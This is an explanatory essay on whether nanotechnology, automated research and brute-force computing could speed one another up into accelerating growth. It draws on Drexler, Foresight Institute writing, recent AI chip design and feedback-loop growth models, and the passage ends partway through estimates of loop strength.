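# Mutually amplifying technologies: could nanotechnology, automated research and brute-force computing compound into rapid change?

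## What would it mean for these three technologies to amplify one another?

Since the 1980s, a small group of engineers, computer scientists and futurists has argued that certain technologies could speed up one another's development, perhaps enough to make technology change far faster than at any time in the economic record. The argument mostly concerns three technologies: atomically precise manufacturing, automated research and brute-force search by computer. Atomically precise manufacturing would produce enormously powerful computers. Those computers would do research and engineering, much of it by trying many alternatives, and would design better manufacturing equipment. This loop might cause rapid change, or it might help only a little.

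### The three technologies

Atomically precise manufacturing means building products by placing molecules or molecular fragments in chosen positions. Older texts call it molecular nanotechnology or molecular manufacturing. So far it consists of laboratory work with scanning probe microscopes, which hold a very fine tip almost in contact with a surface. Physicists have used them to move single atoms for more than three decades. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used one to build carbon structures on a silicon surface capped with hydrogen. Their method, mechanosynthesis, uses mechanical positioning to bring a reactive fragment to the spot where it should bond. Building upward from a surface requires placing fragments reliably at sites chosen beforehand, then doing further chemistry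 on what is already there. Removing material matters too, and *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) covers both adding and removing it.

A nanofactory is a proposed machine that would make large products by atomically precise manufacturing, possibly including copies of itself. *From Feynman to Nanofactories*, an overview from the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that the engineer Eric Drexler co-founded, describes a desktop machine that works in a vacuum. It holds reactive fragments in position to within less than a nanometre (a billionth of a metre), joins them into small parts, and joins those into larger ones over several stages. Mechanical motions at that scale are about a million times faster than comparable motions at human scale, so the institute expects a product of trillions of trillions of atoms to take only hours or days to make. Its example is a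 laptop with a billion processors. Nobody has built such a machine. The case for it rests on calculation, simulation, and the fact that living cells already assemble proteins one small molecule at a time.

Companies now use the word "nanotechnology" for different products, such as ultrafine powders for coatings and materials with carbon nanotubes mixed in. Works in Progress' *Nanotechnology’s spring* (2022), a magazine essay on the field, traces the confusion to the US National Nanotechnology Initiative, which President Clinton proposed in 2000. A planning document for the initiative described building large structures atom by atom. Once funding began, the initiative defined its subject as the understanding and control of matter between roughly 1 and 100 nanometres. A nanotube that forms in a bulk chemical process qualifies under that definition because of its size alone, even though nobody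 chose where any of its atoms went.

Computer chips have features small enough to count as nanotechnology, and they are far more intricate than any powder. The essay still excludes them, because chipmakers deposit and etch atoms in bulk and a transistor in 2022 held tens of thousands of atoms. Others are less strict, and even the Foresight Institute conceded around 2009 that recent processors were nanotechnology by some definitions. The strict usage suits the argument about amplification better, because that argument is about what would follow from control over each atom. The success of sunscreen or microchips doesn't bear on it directly.

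Automated research is research and engineering in which machines do the designing, testing or choosing that people used to do. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes the A-Lab at the University of California, Berkeley, where robots mix powders, bake them, examine the product with X-rays and measure how well it conducts ions. Each result feeds the next experiment. The work runs through the night without people, but if a rack jams or an ingredient runs out, everything halts and a graduate student gets an alert. In biology, OpenAI and the company Ginkgo Bioworks have handed more of the thinking to machines. An AI model designed experiments, an automated laboratory ran them, and the model revised its designs, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*.

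Brute-force search, the simplest of the three, means finding a solution by generating and checking very many candidates, with little insight to narrow them down. In 1998, for example, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine to break messages encrypted with the US government's standard cipher of the time. The cipher had about 72 quadrillion possible keys, and the machine found the right one in 56 hours, after trying roughly a quarter of them. Its designers had not discovered any flaw in the cipher. They relied on fast chips and an automatic check, which is a test that a computer can run reliably and with little computation to tell whether a candidate works. Here the test was whether the decoded message looked like ordinary text.

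Search of this kind lets people substitute computing power for understanding. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on machine intelligence, says that with more hardware, AI builders need less understanding and are more likely to rely on brute force. It also treats hardware and software as partly interchangeable, so that a poor algorithm on a big machine can match a good algorithm on a small one. If atomically precise manufacturing made computers vastly cheaper, some problems that now require a clever idea would become solvable by brute force.

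### What counts as amplification

Two technologies amplify each other when progress in each speeds up progress in the other. Three technologies can also form a ring, in which A speeds up B, B speeds up C, and C speeds up A, without every pair having to help each other directly. Both arrangements are feedback loops, meaning that an improvement in one technology helps bring about further improvement in that same technology.

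For technologies to amplify one another, progress in one must help improve another. Headphones and music players are complements in use and sell together, but better headphones don't help an engineer design the next player. However, sales also bring in money that can pay for research. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) counts this as a feedback loop in its own right, because people put more resources into developing a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. That seems right, so the boundary between complements and amplifying technologies is a little blurred. Joint sales can close a loop, but only if they fund research and the extra spending leads to extra progress.

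A technology can also help almost every field without those fields doing much to improve it. Economists call a technology with very wide uses a general-purpose technology, and electric light is a simple example. It let laboratories in every field work into the evening, but very little of what they found went into making better lamps. Some general-purpose technologies, most obviously computers, are improved by the fields they help, so one has to check each case.

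Bostrom's "technology coupling" is easier to confuse with amplification, because both involve one technology leading to another. Two technologies are coupled when developing one predictably tends to bring about the other, either as a necessary precursor or as an obvious next step. Bostrom's main example is brain emulation, which means copying a particular brain's workings in software. People who try to build emulations may well end up with "neuromorphic" AI instead, which borrows some of the brain's methods without copying any particular brain. Coupling concerns which technologies arrive and in what order, and it can happen just once, in one direction. Neuromorphic AI might then speed up work on emulation, but the two would be coupled even if it didn't.

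### The navigation unit and the machine shop

The satellite navigation unit is a good test case for the definition. The example comes from J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist who helped found a company that made design software for molecular machines, in *Foresight — with Peripheral Vision*, an essay that seems to date from late 2008. The unit, on sale in any electronics shop, holds a map of the continent, plans routes, talks, and understands a few spoken commands. It would have astonished an AI researcher of the 1960s, but owning one does not help anyone build the next AI device. Hall thinks the same is true of a chess program and of the iPod. The iPod's memory was approaching molecular density, but the device would not help anyone build a machine for repairing cells.

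By the definition above, Hall is right about the navigation unit, which drew on decades of research but contributed little to further research. His chess example is less convincing now, because AI researchers used programs that learned to play board games to test methods they then applied to other problems. Whether a product feeds back may depend on the uses people later find for it, which are hard to predict.

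The gadgets lack what Hall calls autogeny. In a post for the Foresight Institute, he defines it as the ability of a machine system to make more of itself, or more generally to make its own parts and assemble or replace them as needed. He distinguishes it from autopoiesis, a better-known term in biology for systems that rebuild themselves continuously, as living cells do. An autogenous machine need not do that, so a simple nanofactory could make every part of another nanofactory and still need somebody to fix it when it broke. Hall's candidates for autogenous technologies include biotechnology (life already reproduces), software, robots that work in robot factories, and desktop fabricators.

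Autogeny and mutual amplification overlap, but neither implies the other. A machine that makes perfect copies of itself, much as bacteria do, gives its owner more machines but not better ones. Technologies can also amplify each other when neither is autogenous alone. Better chips run better design programs, which help engineers lay out better chips, although neither a chip nor a design program can make another of its own kind. *Foresight 2010*, the Foresight Institute's announcement of a conference on molecular manufacturing and AI, allows for both cases when it refers to feedback loops "within and between the technologies".

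### Where the idea came from

The physicist Richard Feynman had already described a loop within manufacturing in 1959, imagining a pair of remote-controlled hands that make another pair a quarter the size, which make a still smaller pair, and so on until the hands can handle atoms. Drexler proposed a different route in 1981, starting from proteins, and brought the subject to the public in 1986 with his book *Engines of Creation*. In it, he predicted that manufacturing and machine intelligence would advance each other. Molecular machines would help engineers make much faster computers and eventually true AI, and automated design systems would lay out molecular machinery too complex for human designers.

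Hall, in another post for the Foresight Institute, judged the forecast about design so accurate that people had stopped noticing it. He argued that no team with pencil and paper could design a modern engineered system. In the 1990s he had written a program that designed microprocessors from a description of the instructions they should carry out, and by then colleagues already regarded such work as routine design automation and hardly AI. His point is fair, but it supports only part of Drexler's picture, because the molecular machinery that automated systems were supposed to design did not arrive.

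Kurzweil made the idea far more general. In the 2001 essay he argues that evolution, with technology as its latest phase, works by positive feedback, because the more capable methods from one stage are used to create the next. In a talk on the website Edge, he gives the everyday example of engineers designing the first computers with pencil, paper, screwdrivers and wire. Half a century later, they set some high-level parameters and computers worked out twelve levels of intermediate design. The example is sound, but the general law is harder to use because it covers cells, stone tools and microchips alike, and so gives little guidance on which technology helps which, or by how much.

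*Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, a 2002 report backed by the US National Science Foundation and Department of Commerce, proposed that nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science were merging because all of them increasingly worked with matter at the nanoscale. Its editors were Mihail Roco, a leading figure in the national nanotechnology programme, and the sociologist William Sims Bainbridge. In a short verse in the report, cognitive scientists think of a thing, nanotechnologists build it, biologists implement it, and information technologists monitor and control it. The verse describes a production line, in which the last field need not make the first one faster, so convergence in this sense can be valuable without any feedback loop.

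The Foresight Institute's overview describes a loop that starts with manufacturing costs. If a nanofactory can make almost anything for the price of raw materials and energy, tens of cents per kilogram, then the largest remaining cost may well be design. Machines that could design products thousands of times faster than human teams would therefore be valuable. Those machines would in turn benefit from computers thousands of times more powerful and thousands of times cheaper, which nanofactories could make. The institute concludes that progress in nanotechnology and in artificial general intelligence will be "mutually accelerating".

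The argument requires less capable machines than its conclusion suggests. According to the overview, they would need to do competent engineering, but not reproduce the full range of human thought. The argument still has a gap, because machines that design products for a nanofactory, such as spacecraft or medical robots, do not thereby improve the nanofactory. For the technologies to amplify one another, some of that design effort would have to go into better manufacturing equipment, and succeed.

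### A loop can be real and small

Even if all the links hold, dramatic change doesn't necessarily follow. Suppose a factory's computers improve by 10 percent. The better computers help the engineers, the engineers improve the factory, and the computers improve by a further 1 percent. The next cycle adds 0.1 percent. The total gain levels off at about 11 percent until a new idea comes from outside, so the feedback has added only about one percentage point. The strength of the feedback depends on how large each gain is relative to the one before it.

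According to the Foresight Institute's conference announcement, positive feedback is nothing new in economies, and the issue is the size of the exponent. Economies since the Industrial Revolution have grown by up to 7 percent a year, which doubles output in about ten years. Computing capability had grown by up to 70 percent a year, which doubles it in about sixteen months. Hall expected nearly everything to begin changing at the faster rate once autogenous technology took hold. But the same announcement lists the machine shop, which makes parts for shop machines, among the autogenous systems that already exist, and economies full of machine shops have still grown at the slower rate. Even steady growth of 70 percent a year is ordinary exponential growth. The claim that growth will accelerate, with each doubling taking less time than the one before, is much stronger, and the existence of a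 feedback loop is not enough to establish it.

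## How would each technology speed up the other two?

Each of the three technologies might speed up the other two, which makes six possible links. Faster computers already help automated research, and automated research already helps engineers design faster computers. Both technologies also help a little with atomically precise manufacturing. The two links from atomically precise manufacturing to the others are only proposals, because nobody has a nanofactory.

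### Computing and automated research

More computing power helps automated research fairly directly. A program can try more candidate designs, simulate each one in finer detail, or use a larger model that better predicts what to try next. This requires software that can turn extra computation into better designs, and for a long time there was little of it. In a letter to readers in *Engines of Creation 2.0*, the twentieth-anniversary edition of his book, Drexler (2006) wrote that computing power had grown 10,000-fold since 1986, but conceded that machine intelligence still lacked the new ideas it needed. The ideas that eventually worked, mainly training large neural networks on large amounts of data, also give better results with more computation, which is why this link is strong now.

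AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, shows how automated research and computing speed each other up. Language models generate changes to a program, an automatic check scores the results, and the better versions go into the next round. Google DeepMind (2026) used it to find better rules for what a computer should keep in its fast memory. This took two days, while earlier efforts had taken people months. AlphaEvolve also proposed a circuit that Google's engineers found counterintuitive but efficient, and they put it into the next generation of TPUs, the chips Google uses to run its AI.

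Google had been doing something similar for years on a smaller scale. According to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*, an earlier system called AlphaChip had arranged the circuit blocks on three generations of TPUs by 2024. People still decided what the blocks were and what the chip should do.

OpenAI designed a chip called Jalapeño with Broadcom for running language models. OpenAI (2026) says that its own models sped up parts of the work, and that the project took nine months from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory. Tom's Hardware reports that one kind of multiplier improved by 56 percent over human baselines, a block for low-precision arithmetic by 21 percent, and an accumulator, which keeps running totals, by 10 percent. The units that multiply matrices took up 10 percent less area.

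The nine-month figure needs some caution because Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), who visited OpenAI's labs and tested the chip, count about 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out. Tom's Hardware reports in *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* that a chip of this type usually takes a year and a half to two years to design, and that Broadcom saves time by reusing its logic from one customer's chip to the next. AI probably saved some months, but nobody outside the two companies can tell how many.

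Jalapeño also feeds back into AI development, but indirectly. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not design the chip for training new models and expected to have only a limited number of systems in place in 2026. The chip can still make it cheaper to run models that do research. OpenAI describes a "flywheel" in which better infrastructure leads to better models and products, and the revenue pays for the next round of infrastructure. This loop is partly technical and partly the loop through sales that Kurzweil described in 2001.

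Several startups have given AI more of the design work. Kundu, in *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch*, reports that an agent from Verkor.io turned a 219-word specification into a complete processor layout in 12 hours. In simulation, the processor barely kept up with a cheap Intel chip from 2011. Two human architects wrote the specification for Redwood, an AI chip from Architect Labs, and the company says its AI designed the logic, checked the design and wrote the firmware in under two weeks. AI agents devised a new processor architecture for Frostbite, which followed in November. Downing (2026), in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, reports that it has 4.59 times the performance per watt of a simple core that runs instructions strictly in order, or 3.83 times on the 15 workloads without AI tuning.

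None of these three had been manufactured when the reports appeared. If Frostbite's advantage survives manufacture, automated design will have moved from percentage-level gains to gains of several times over, at least against a modest baseline. But a clever design does not make a wafer cheaper to etch, and most of the price a data centre pays for a chip covers things other than design. Computing and automated research do speed each other up, but they still depend on chip factories, which improve at their own pace.

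### What a nanofactory would contribute

Atomically precise manufacturing would help computing by greatly improving that factory step. Smaller and more exact parts would switch faster and waste less energy, and a machine that can copy itself would make them cheaply. Drexler described a 10-kilogram nanofactory that makes 10 kilograms of products in a few hours, such as a stack of laptops with a billion processors each. With raw materials at a dollar per kilogram, he put the cost of such a computer at about a dime, which implies a laptop weighing 100 grams. He assumed that materials would be the main cost, which requires the factory to be cheap, fast and nearly free of errors.

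In a 1991 chapter, now online as the Foresight Institute's *The Spiral of Capability*, Drexler and his co-authors gave an economic argument for this link. The constant pressure on chipmakers to shrink their devices seemed to be leading them towards molecular manufacturing. John Walker, a founder of the design-software company Autodesk, expected molecular devices to be a thousand times faster, cheaper and more energy-efficient than the electronics of the day. He thought the industry might be less than ten years from the limits of its existing methods. Federico Capasso of Bell Labs mentioned 150 nanometres as one guess at the size where problems would start.

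Chipmakers shrank circuit features below 150 nanometres around the turn of the century and kept shrinking them by refining the same bulk methods. Commercial pressure was as strong as Walker and Capasso believed, but it led to better lithography (printing circuits with light). That weakens the idea that demand for computers will produce atomically precise manufacturing more or less automatically. It doesn't show how good the computers would be if somebody did build a nanofactory.

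The same chapter describes how molecular manufacturing would help research, because people learn faster when they can build and test things faster. It compares spaceflight, where trying a new idea could take years or decades, with software, where it took minutes or hours. Personal-computer software went through several commercial generations while the design of the Space Shuttle did not change. According to the chapter, molecular manufacturing would make hardware more like software. Early machines might take a second or so for each chemical step, and later ones a millionth of a second. A part that needs 10,000 steps would take nearly three hours at the first speed and a hundredth of a second at the second. Materials would cost so little that people could experiment on a hobby budget.

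This would help most where researchers spend their time waiting for parts and equipment. It would do less for a study of ageing, because researchers would still have to wait for the subjects to age. A weak version of the link already exists without atomic precision. Robotic laboratories such as Berkeley's A-Lab shorten the wait between tests using ordinary powders and furnaces.

### From software back to the factory

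To complete a loop, computing or automated research has to improve atomically precise manufacturing. Computing does so through simulation, which lets engineers calculate whether a reactive fragment will bond where they want it, or whether a molecular bearing will turn smoothly, before anyone tries to make one. Drexler credited the 10,000-fold growth in computing power with larger and more accurate models of molecular systems. *The Spiral of Capability* added that good simulators would relieve a shortage of people who knew both chemistry and mechanical design, since an engineer could learn the chemical rules by tinkering.

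Extra computing power helps nanotechnology design less than it seems to. In the usual form of density functional theory, a standard way of calculating how atoms bond, the amount of computation grows roughly as the cube of the number of atoms, so a computer 10,000 times more powerful can handle only about 22 times as many atoms in the same time. Cruder methods scale better but are less reliable for chemical reactions, which a nanofactory's designer most needs to get right.

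Automated research would go further and choose what to simulate and what to build. Some of this has started. Google's Pushmeet Kohli lists complex molecular simulations among the work in which AlphaEvolve has helped researchers. Neighbouring fields have also made progress. By 2006, according to Drexler, biochemists could design and make a new protein in weeks and million-atom structures of folded DNA in a working day. These structures assemble themselves as the molecules fold and stick together, so no machine places the pieces. Drexler hoped to reach advanced molecular manufacturing in steps by combining the two, using DNA as a frame and proteins to attach useful components at exact positions on it.

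Twenty years later, nobody has built a nanofactory by that route or any other. Both links into manufacturing are weak at best. They depend on design being the main obstacle, and would matter much less if the harder problem were getting a physical tool to carry out the design reliably.

### Drexler's scenario

In chapter 5 of the original 1986 *Engines of Creation*, Drexler combined several of these links into one scenario. It starts with computer-aided design, in which an engineer sketches and a computer simulates. The software gradually does more of the work, until the engineer only states goals and chooses among its solutions. Later the software works without an engineer. Meanwhile, it helps people develop the assembler, his word for a molecular machine that positions reactive molecules and can build copies of itself. Assemblers then build computers that think a million times faster than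 a brain. Those computers do engineering so quickly that many fields soon reach the limits of physical law and stop advancing.

By 1992 Drexler had dropped the idea of tiny self-copying machines because he thought they were needlessly complicated and that desktop factories would do the job better. The scenario still works, since these nanofactories could also build the fast computers.

His evidence that automated engineering had already begun was EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. EURISKO used rules of thumb and could revise them according to how well they worked. Lenat gave it the rulebook of a war game about fleets of spaceships and a battle simulator. EURISKO designed and tested fleets overnight, and in the morning Lenat discarded the bad ones and gave the program some help. Their odd-looking fleet won the national tournament in 1981. The organisers changed the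 rules, and Lenat and EURISKO won again in 1982 with a very different fleet. Lenat gave himself about 60 percent of the credit.

The field did not develop through successors to EURISKO, although Drexler had expected it to. Lenat had written EURISKO's starting rules by hand, and he spent most of his later career on a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand. The first AI features in commercial chip-design software, in the early 2020s, used machine learning to search for layouts that better met goals engineers had set. By 2026, as Tom's Hardware describes, agents could write circuit descriptions, run the design tools, read the results and try again. AlphaEvolve uses the same cycle of proposing, testing and selecting as EURISKO, but its proposals come from language models trained on huge amounts of human writing and code, so nobody has to supply the rules of thumb.

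Drexler's forecast about engineers was still pretty good. Working with ordinary chips, Redwood's two architects wrote down what they wanted and left most of the rest to the machine, which is close to the middle stage he described. Drexler also expected automated engineering to begin before assemblers, but he expected assemblers to provide the enormous speed that came next.

### Checking the coffee mug

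Drexler supposed that a machine organised like a brain could think a million times as fast, because electrical signals travel about a million times faster than nerve impulses, which move at less than 100 metres per second. He pictured the machine as a block of sapphire the size of a coffee mug, with circuits lining the cooling channels inside. It would draw 15 megawatts and do a year of an engineer's design work every ten seconds.

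The arithmetic holds up:

- **Power.** A brain runs on about 15 watts, and a million times 15 watts is 15 megawatts.
- **Time.** An engineer who works eight hours a day, every day of the year, puts in about 10.5 million seconds. At a millionfold speed that takes 10.5 seconds. With weekends and holidays off, it would be nearer seven.
- **Energy.** Fifteen megawatts for ten seconds is 150 megajoules, or about 42 kilowatt-hours. At ordinary industrial prices an engineer-year would cost a few dollars in electricity.
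- **Output.** An hour contains 360 periods of ten seconds, so the block would do 360 engineer-years of work an hour.

The cooling would work too. Drexler allowed three tons of water a minute, which 15 megawatts would warm by a little over 70 degrees Celsius, from room temperature to not far below boiling. Supplying that much power looks less exotic now than in 1986. OpenAI plans to deploy its chips at gigawatt scale, and one gigawatt would run about 67 of these blocks.

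The assumptions behind the arithmetic are harder to accept. Drexler assumed that heat rises only in proportion to speed, which means that each operation uses the same energy however fast the machine runs. Faster operations usually take more energy, because moving parts meet more drag and a transistor generally needs a higher voltage to switch faster. If heat rose with the square of speed, the block would need 15 terawatts, which is most of the power that humanity now uses. A designer could get around this by running many slower processors side by side. That would preserve the total amount of work, but no single train of thought would run a million times faster, and some engineering problems are hard to split among processors.

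The comparison with nerve impulses concerns only hardware. It produces engineer-years only if the machine's software can do engineering about as well as a person, and nobody had such software in 1986. The estimate also counts design work, not finished products. Drexler accepted that experiments would slow these machines down, though he thought they would need fewer experiments because objects made to exact specifications should behave more predictably than forged metal.

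The calculation shows only that design work would become almost free if somebody had both software with an engineer's ability and a nanofactory that could build hardware as efficient as the brain but a million times faster. It gives no reason to expect either one by a particular date.

### Design-ahead

Another reason Drexler expected a sudden jump was design-ahead, which means designing products in detail before the machines that could build them exist. After most inventions, useful products arrive gradually because designers have to learn what the new tool can do. If engineers can learn that from simulations beforehand, they can finish many designs before the tool exists. When the first nanofactory works, its owners can start building any of them.

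A rough calculation shows how automation would affect the number of designs ready for the first nanofactory. Suppose engineers complete 100 usable designs a year and the nanofactory arrives in 20 years. It would start with 2,000 designs. If automated engineering made design ten times faster and also brought the nanofactory forward to year ten, the nanofactory would start with 10,000, because the faster pace would more than make up for the shorter wait. Drexler made the same point when he argued that automated engineering would both hasten the breakthrough and enlarge the leap after it. The designs that matter most for the feedback loop are those for better computers and better nanofactories, since designs for products such as furniture would not speed up further progress.

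People already practise design-ahead on a small scale. For example, Verkor's agent laid out its processor with an academic design kit that models a 7-nanometre process. The nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas has worked much further ahead. The Foresight Institute says he designed many medical robots decades before anyone could manufacture them.

The weakness is that a design depends on guesses about the factory. Drexler switched from free-floating assemblers to a desktop factory, so an engineer who had spent the late 1980s designing products for the assemblers would have had to redo at least some of the work. A real nanofactory may also use different chemistry from the one in the simulations, which would make much of the design work useless. Walker observed, in *The Spiral of Capability*, that even a technology of enormous potential can lie dormant unless its developers earn something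 along the way. Few companies will pay for thousands of detailed designs that they can't sell for decades. Automated engineering would ease this problem by making speculative designs cheap.

Design-ahead seems most plausible for simple things. The Foresight chapter describes structural materials, such as carbon in diamond-like forms, as much simpler than molecular electronics. An engineer could design a strong beam in advance with some confidence, but a computer with trillions of moving or switching parts is far more likely to have unexpected problems that appear only when somebody builds it.

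### Which links does the argument need?

Drexler's loop runs from manufacturing to computing to research and back to manufacturing. It needs all three links, or a substitute for the missing one.

| Link | State in late 2026 | If only this link failed |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing to computing | Proposed | No cheap, very fast computers. Nanofactories might still speed up research by building equipment. |
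| Computing to research | Works | People would have to do the engineering themselves, however good their computers were. |
| Research to manufacturing | Weak | Nanofactories would make many new products, but only human engineers would improve the nanofactories. |
| Research to computing | Works, with mostly modest gains so far | The loop would survive, with nanofactories building computers that people designed. |
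| Manufacturing to research | Proposed | Experiments would stay slow, and simulation would have to do more of the work. |
| Computing to manufacturing | Weak | Engineers would have to test molecular machinery by building it, and design-ahead would mostly fail. |

Of the three links in Drexler's loop, only the one from computing to research works well. The other two involve atomically precise manufacturing. Manufacturing can't yet speed up computing because no nanofactory exists to build the computers. Research has begun to help manufacturing through simulation and through protein and DNA design, but better software has not yet produced a machine that builds things the way a nanofactory would. Recent successes in chip design don't change this much, because they strengthen a link that the loop could work without.

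Without atomically precise manufacturing, computing and automated research would still speed each other up. AI helps design chips, factories make them by bulk methods, and the chips run better AI. Software can also improve without new chips. But there would be no mug-sized machine with a millionfold gain in computing power, no ten-cent computers and no stockpile of designs waiting to be built. Expanding chip factories, power stations and laboratories would still require ordinary construction.

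Ordinary construction might become much faster if machines did the work. In Forethought's interview *How fast is post-AGI growth*, a physicist estimates that an economy with free labour could double in size roughly every year. He bases this on input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. The estimate assumes that machines could replace workers throughout mining, construction and manufacturing. The Foresight Institute expects nanofactories to double the stock of capital in days or less. On these two estimates, physical growth without atomically precise manufacturing would be something like a hundred times slower, but still about seven times faster than in China's three decades of rapid growth, when output rose by roughly 10 percent a year and doubled about every seven years.

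## When does a feedback loop make growth accelerate?

A feedback loop makes growth accelerate if each doubling of a technology leads to more than enough extra research to offset the greater difficulty of the next doubling. If it leads to too little, the loop still adds to growth, but each doubling takes longer than the last. Economists compare the two effects with a short equation, which extends fairly easily from one technology to three.

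### One technology

Let A stand for the level of a technology, such as the number of calculations a dollar buys, and R for the research effort that goes into improving it. In a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, the technology's growth rate g depends on both:

g = R^λ · A^(−β)

A constant in front would set the units but wouldn't affect the argument. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much faster progress goes when more people work at once. If λ were 1, doubling the effort would double the growth rate. It is usually lower because people working in parallel duplicate some of one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures diminishing returns. If β were 1, each doubling of the technology would halve the growth rate unless research effort rose.

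With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows for any β above zero. There is a feedback loop only if better technology increases research effort. This could happen if AI did all the research, as Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The amount of AI labour would then equal the amount of computing hardware times software efficiency, so doubling the efficiency would let the same hardware run twice as many AI researchers.

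R then rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). The growth rate rises with A only if λ is larger than β, which means that the loop strength, λ/β, exceeds 1. Loop strength is the number of doublings of the technology that one doubling of research effort can support. In a closed loop, each of those doublings doubles research effort again.

Suppose λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes ten years. The table compares a β of 0.3 with a β of 0.9.

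| Doubling | Loop strength 2 (β = 0.3) | Loop strength 0.67 (β = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 years | 10 years |
| Second | 8.1 years | 12.3 years |
| Third | 6.6 years | 15.2 years |
| Tenth | 1.5 years | 65 years |

If β were also 0.6, every doubling would take ten years, which is ordinary exponential growth. In the accelerating case, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many fit into about 53 years. Mathematicians call the end of that period a singularity. A real technology would reach some limit first, so the equation must stop holding before then.

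A loop with a strength below one can still make growth much faster. If people also keep adding research effort from outside the loop at a steady pace, the feedback multiplies the growth they would otherwise get by 1/(1 − loop strength). At a loop strength of 0.67, growth is about three times as fast. The factory described earlier had a loop strength of 0.1, so a 10 percent gain ended up as about 11 percent.

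### Three technologies

With several technologies, each of which can also draw on the others, the single ratio becomes a matrix, which is a table of numbers. The entry in row i and column j is the number of doublings of technology i that follow from one doubling of technology j, after allowing for diminishing returns in i. The diagonal entries are each technology's effect on itself.

The numbers below are illustrative. Nobody has measured them for these three technologies.

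| Doublings produced in | by one doubling of manufacturing | by one doubling of computing | by one doubling of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomically precise manufacturing | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Computing | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Automated research | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

With computing alone, one doubling leads to a further 0.4 of a doubling, then 0.16, and so on, adding up to two thirds of a doubling before the effect dies out. If computing and research both double, each gains 0.4 of a doubling from itself and 0.35 from the other, for a total of 0.75. The next round adds 0.56, and the rounds add up to three further doublings of each. If all three technologies double, each gains 0.4 + 0.35 + 0.35 = 1.1 doublings in the first round, 1.21 in the second and 1.33 in the third, so the gains grow each round instead of dying out.

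The multiple from one round to the next is called the largest eigenvalue of the matrix. If one technology gains more than another, the first few rounds are uneven, but the proportions then settle and each round becomes a constant multiple of the one before. Here the largest eigenvalue is 0.4 for any technology alone, 0.75 for any pair and 1.1 for all three together, so growth accelerates only in the last case.

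If the link from research to manufacturing were half as strong as the table assumes, 0.175 instead of 0.35, the trio's loop strength would fall from 1.10 to 1.04, and growth could still accelerate. The loop strength would reach the threshold of 1 with a link of about 0.08. Without the link, it would be 0.97, slightly too low for growth to accelerate.

The present situation is worse, because without a nanofactory both links out of manufacturing are zero. The loop strength is then 0.75, the same as for computing and research alone. Better simulation and design software can't change this by themselves, because however much they improve manufacturing, it adds nothing to the loop strength unless it improves computing or research in turn.

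In Drexler's scenario, manufacturing improves computing, computing improves research, and research improves manufacturing. If there are no shortcuts between these steps and no technology affects itself, multiplying the three effects shows whether growth accelerates. If one doubling of manufacturing gave 3 doublings of computing, one doubling of computing gave 0.8 of research, and one doubling of research gave 0.3 of manufacturing, each doubling of manufacturing would lead to only 0.72 of a further doubling, and the feedback would fade. Raising the first effect from 3 to 5 would bring the product to 1.2, enough for growth to accelerate.

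Drexler's millionfold gain in computing speed is about 20 doublings, but they would come all at once, from having nanofactories at all. The strength of the loop depends on how much further improvements to the nanofactory would add, so the size of the first gain doesn't show that this link is strong. If the later gains were small, the first jump would still transform the world's computing, but growth would not accelerate for long.

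### The 2026 innovation network

The most developed version of this mathematics is about AI and the ordinary economy, not nanotechnology. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an innovation network, in which research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive. "Explosive" in the title means accelerating.

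They find that automating research can offset diminishing returns through two feedback loops. One is technological, in which, for instance, better software speeds up chip research and better chips speed up software research. The other is economic, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together overcome diminishing returns.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, restate the exact condition using a matrix. Its rows and columns represent everything that accumulates, such as software efficiency, data, and the computing power for training, experiments and running models. Each entry is the percentage by which a 1 percent increase in one item raises the rate at which another, or the same item, accumulates. Growth accelerates if the largest eigenvalue exceeds one. These entries are not quite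 the same as the doublings in the example above, because here diminishing returns lower the diagonal entries instead of dividing each row, but the largest eigenvalues of both matrices cross one at the same point.

For AI, they reduce the condition to three terms whose sum must exceed one. The first is the direct loop, in which more efficient software makes AI more capable and more capable AI advances software research. The second covers AI income spent on training and data, which also raise capability. The third covers AI income spent on the computing power that researchers use for experiments and for running AI agents. If more capable AI brought in no extra income, the second and third terms would be zero. Income can mean the output of a whole economy or the revenue of one company, so the economic loop can start well before AI shows up in national statistics.

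Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. When software research is fully automated and other sectors are only 5 percent automated, the simulation reaches a singularity within six years. Testing this result requires some idea of how strong the separate loops are.

### How strong are the separate loops?

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) estimates how likely each of three feedback loops is to make AI progress accelerate on its own, once machines do all the work in that loop. The estimates are about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production.

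For software, r is estimated from how fast programs have become more efficient as the number of researchers grew. The estimates are 1.4 for image recognition, 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for a class of general problem solvers. Forethought estimates r for AI at around 1 or slightly higher, which explains the even odds.

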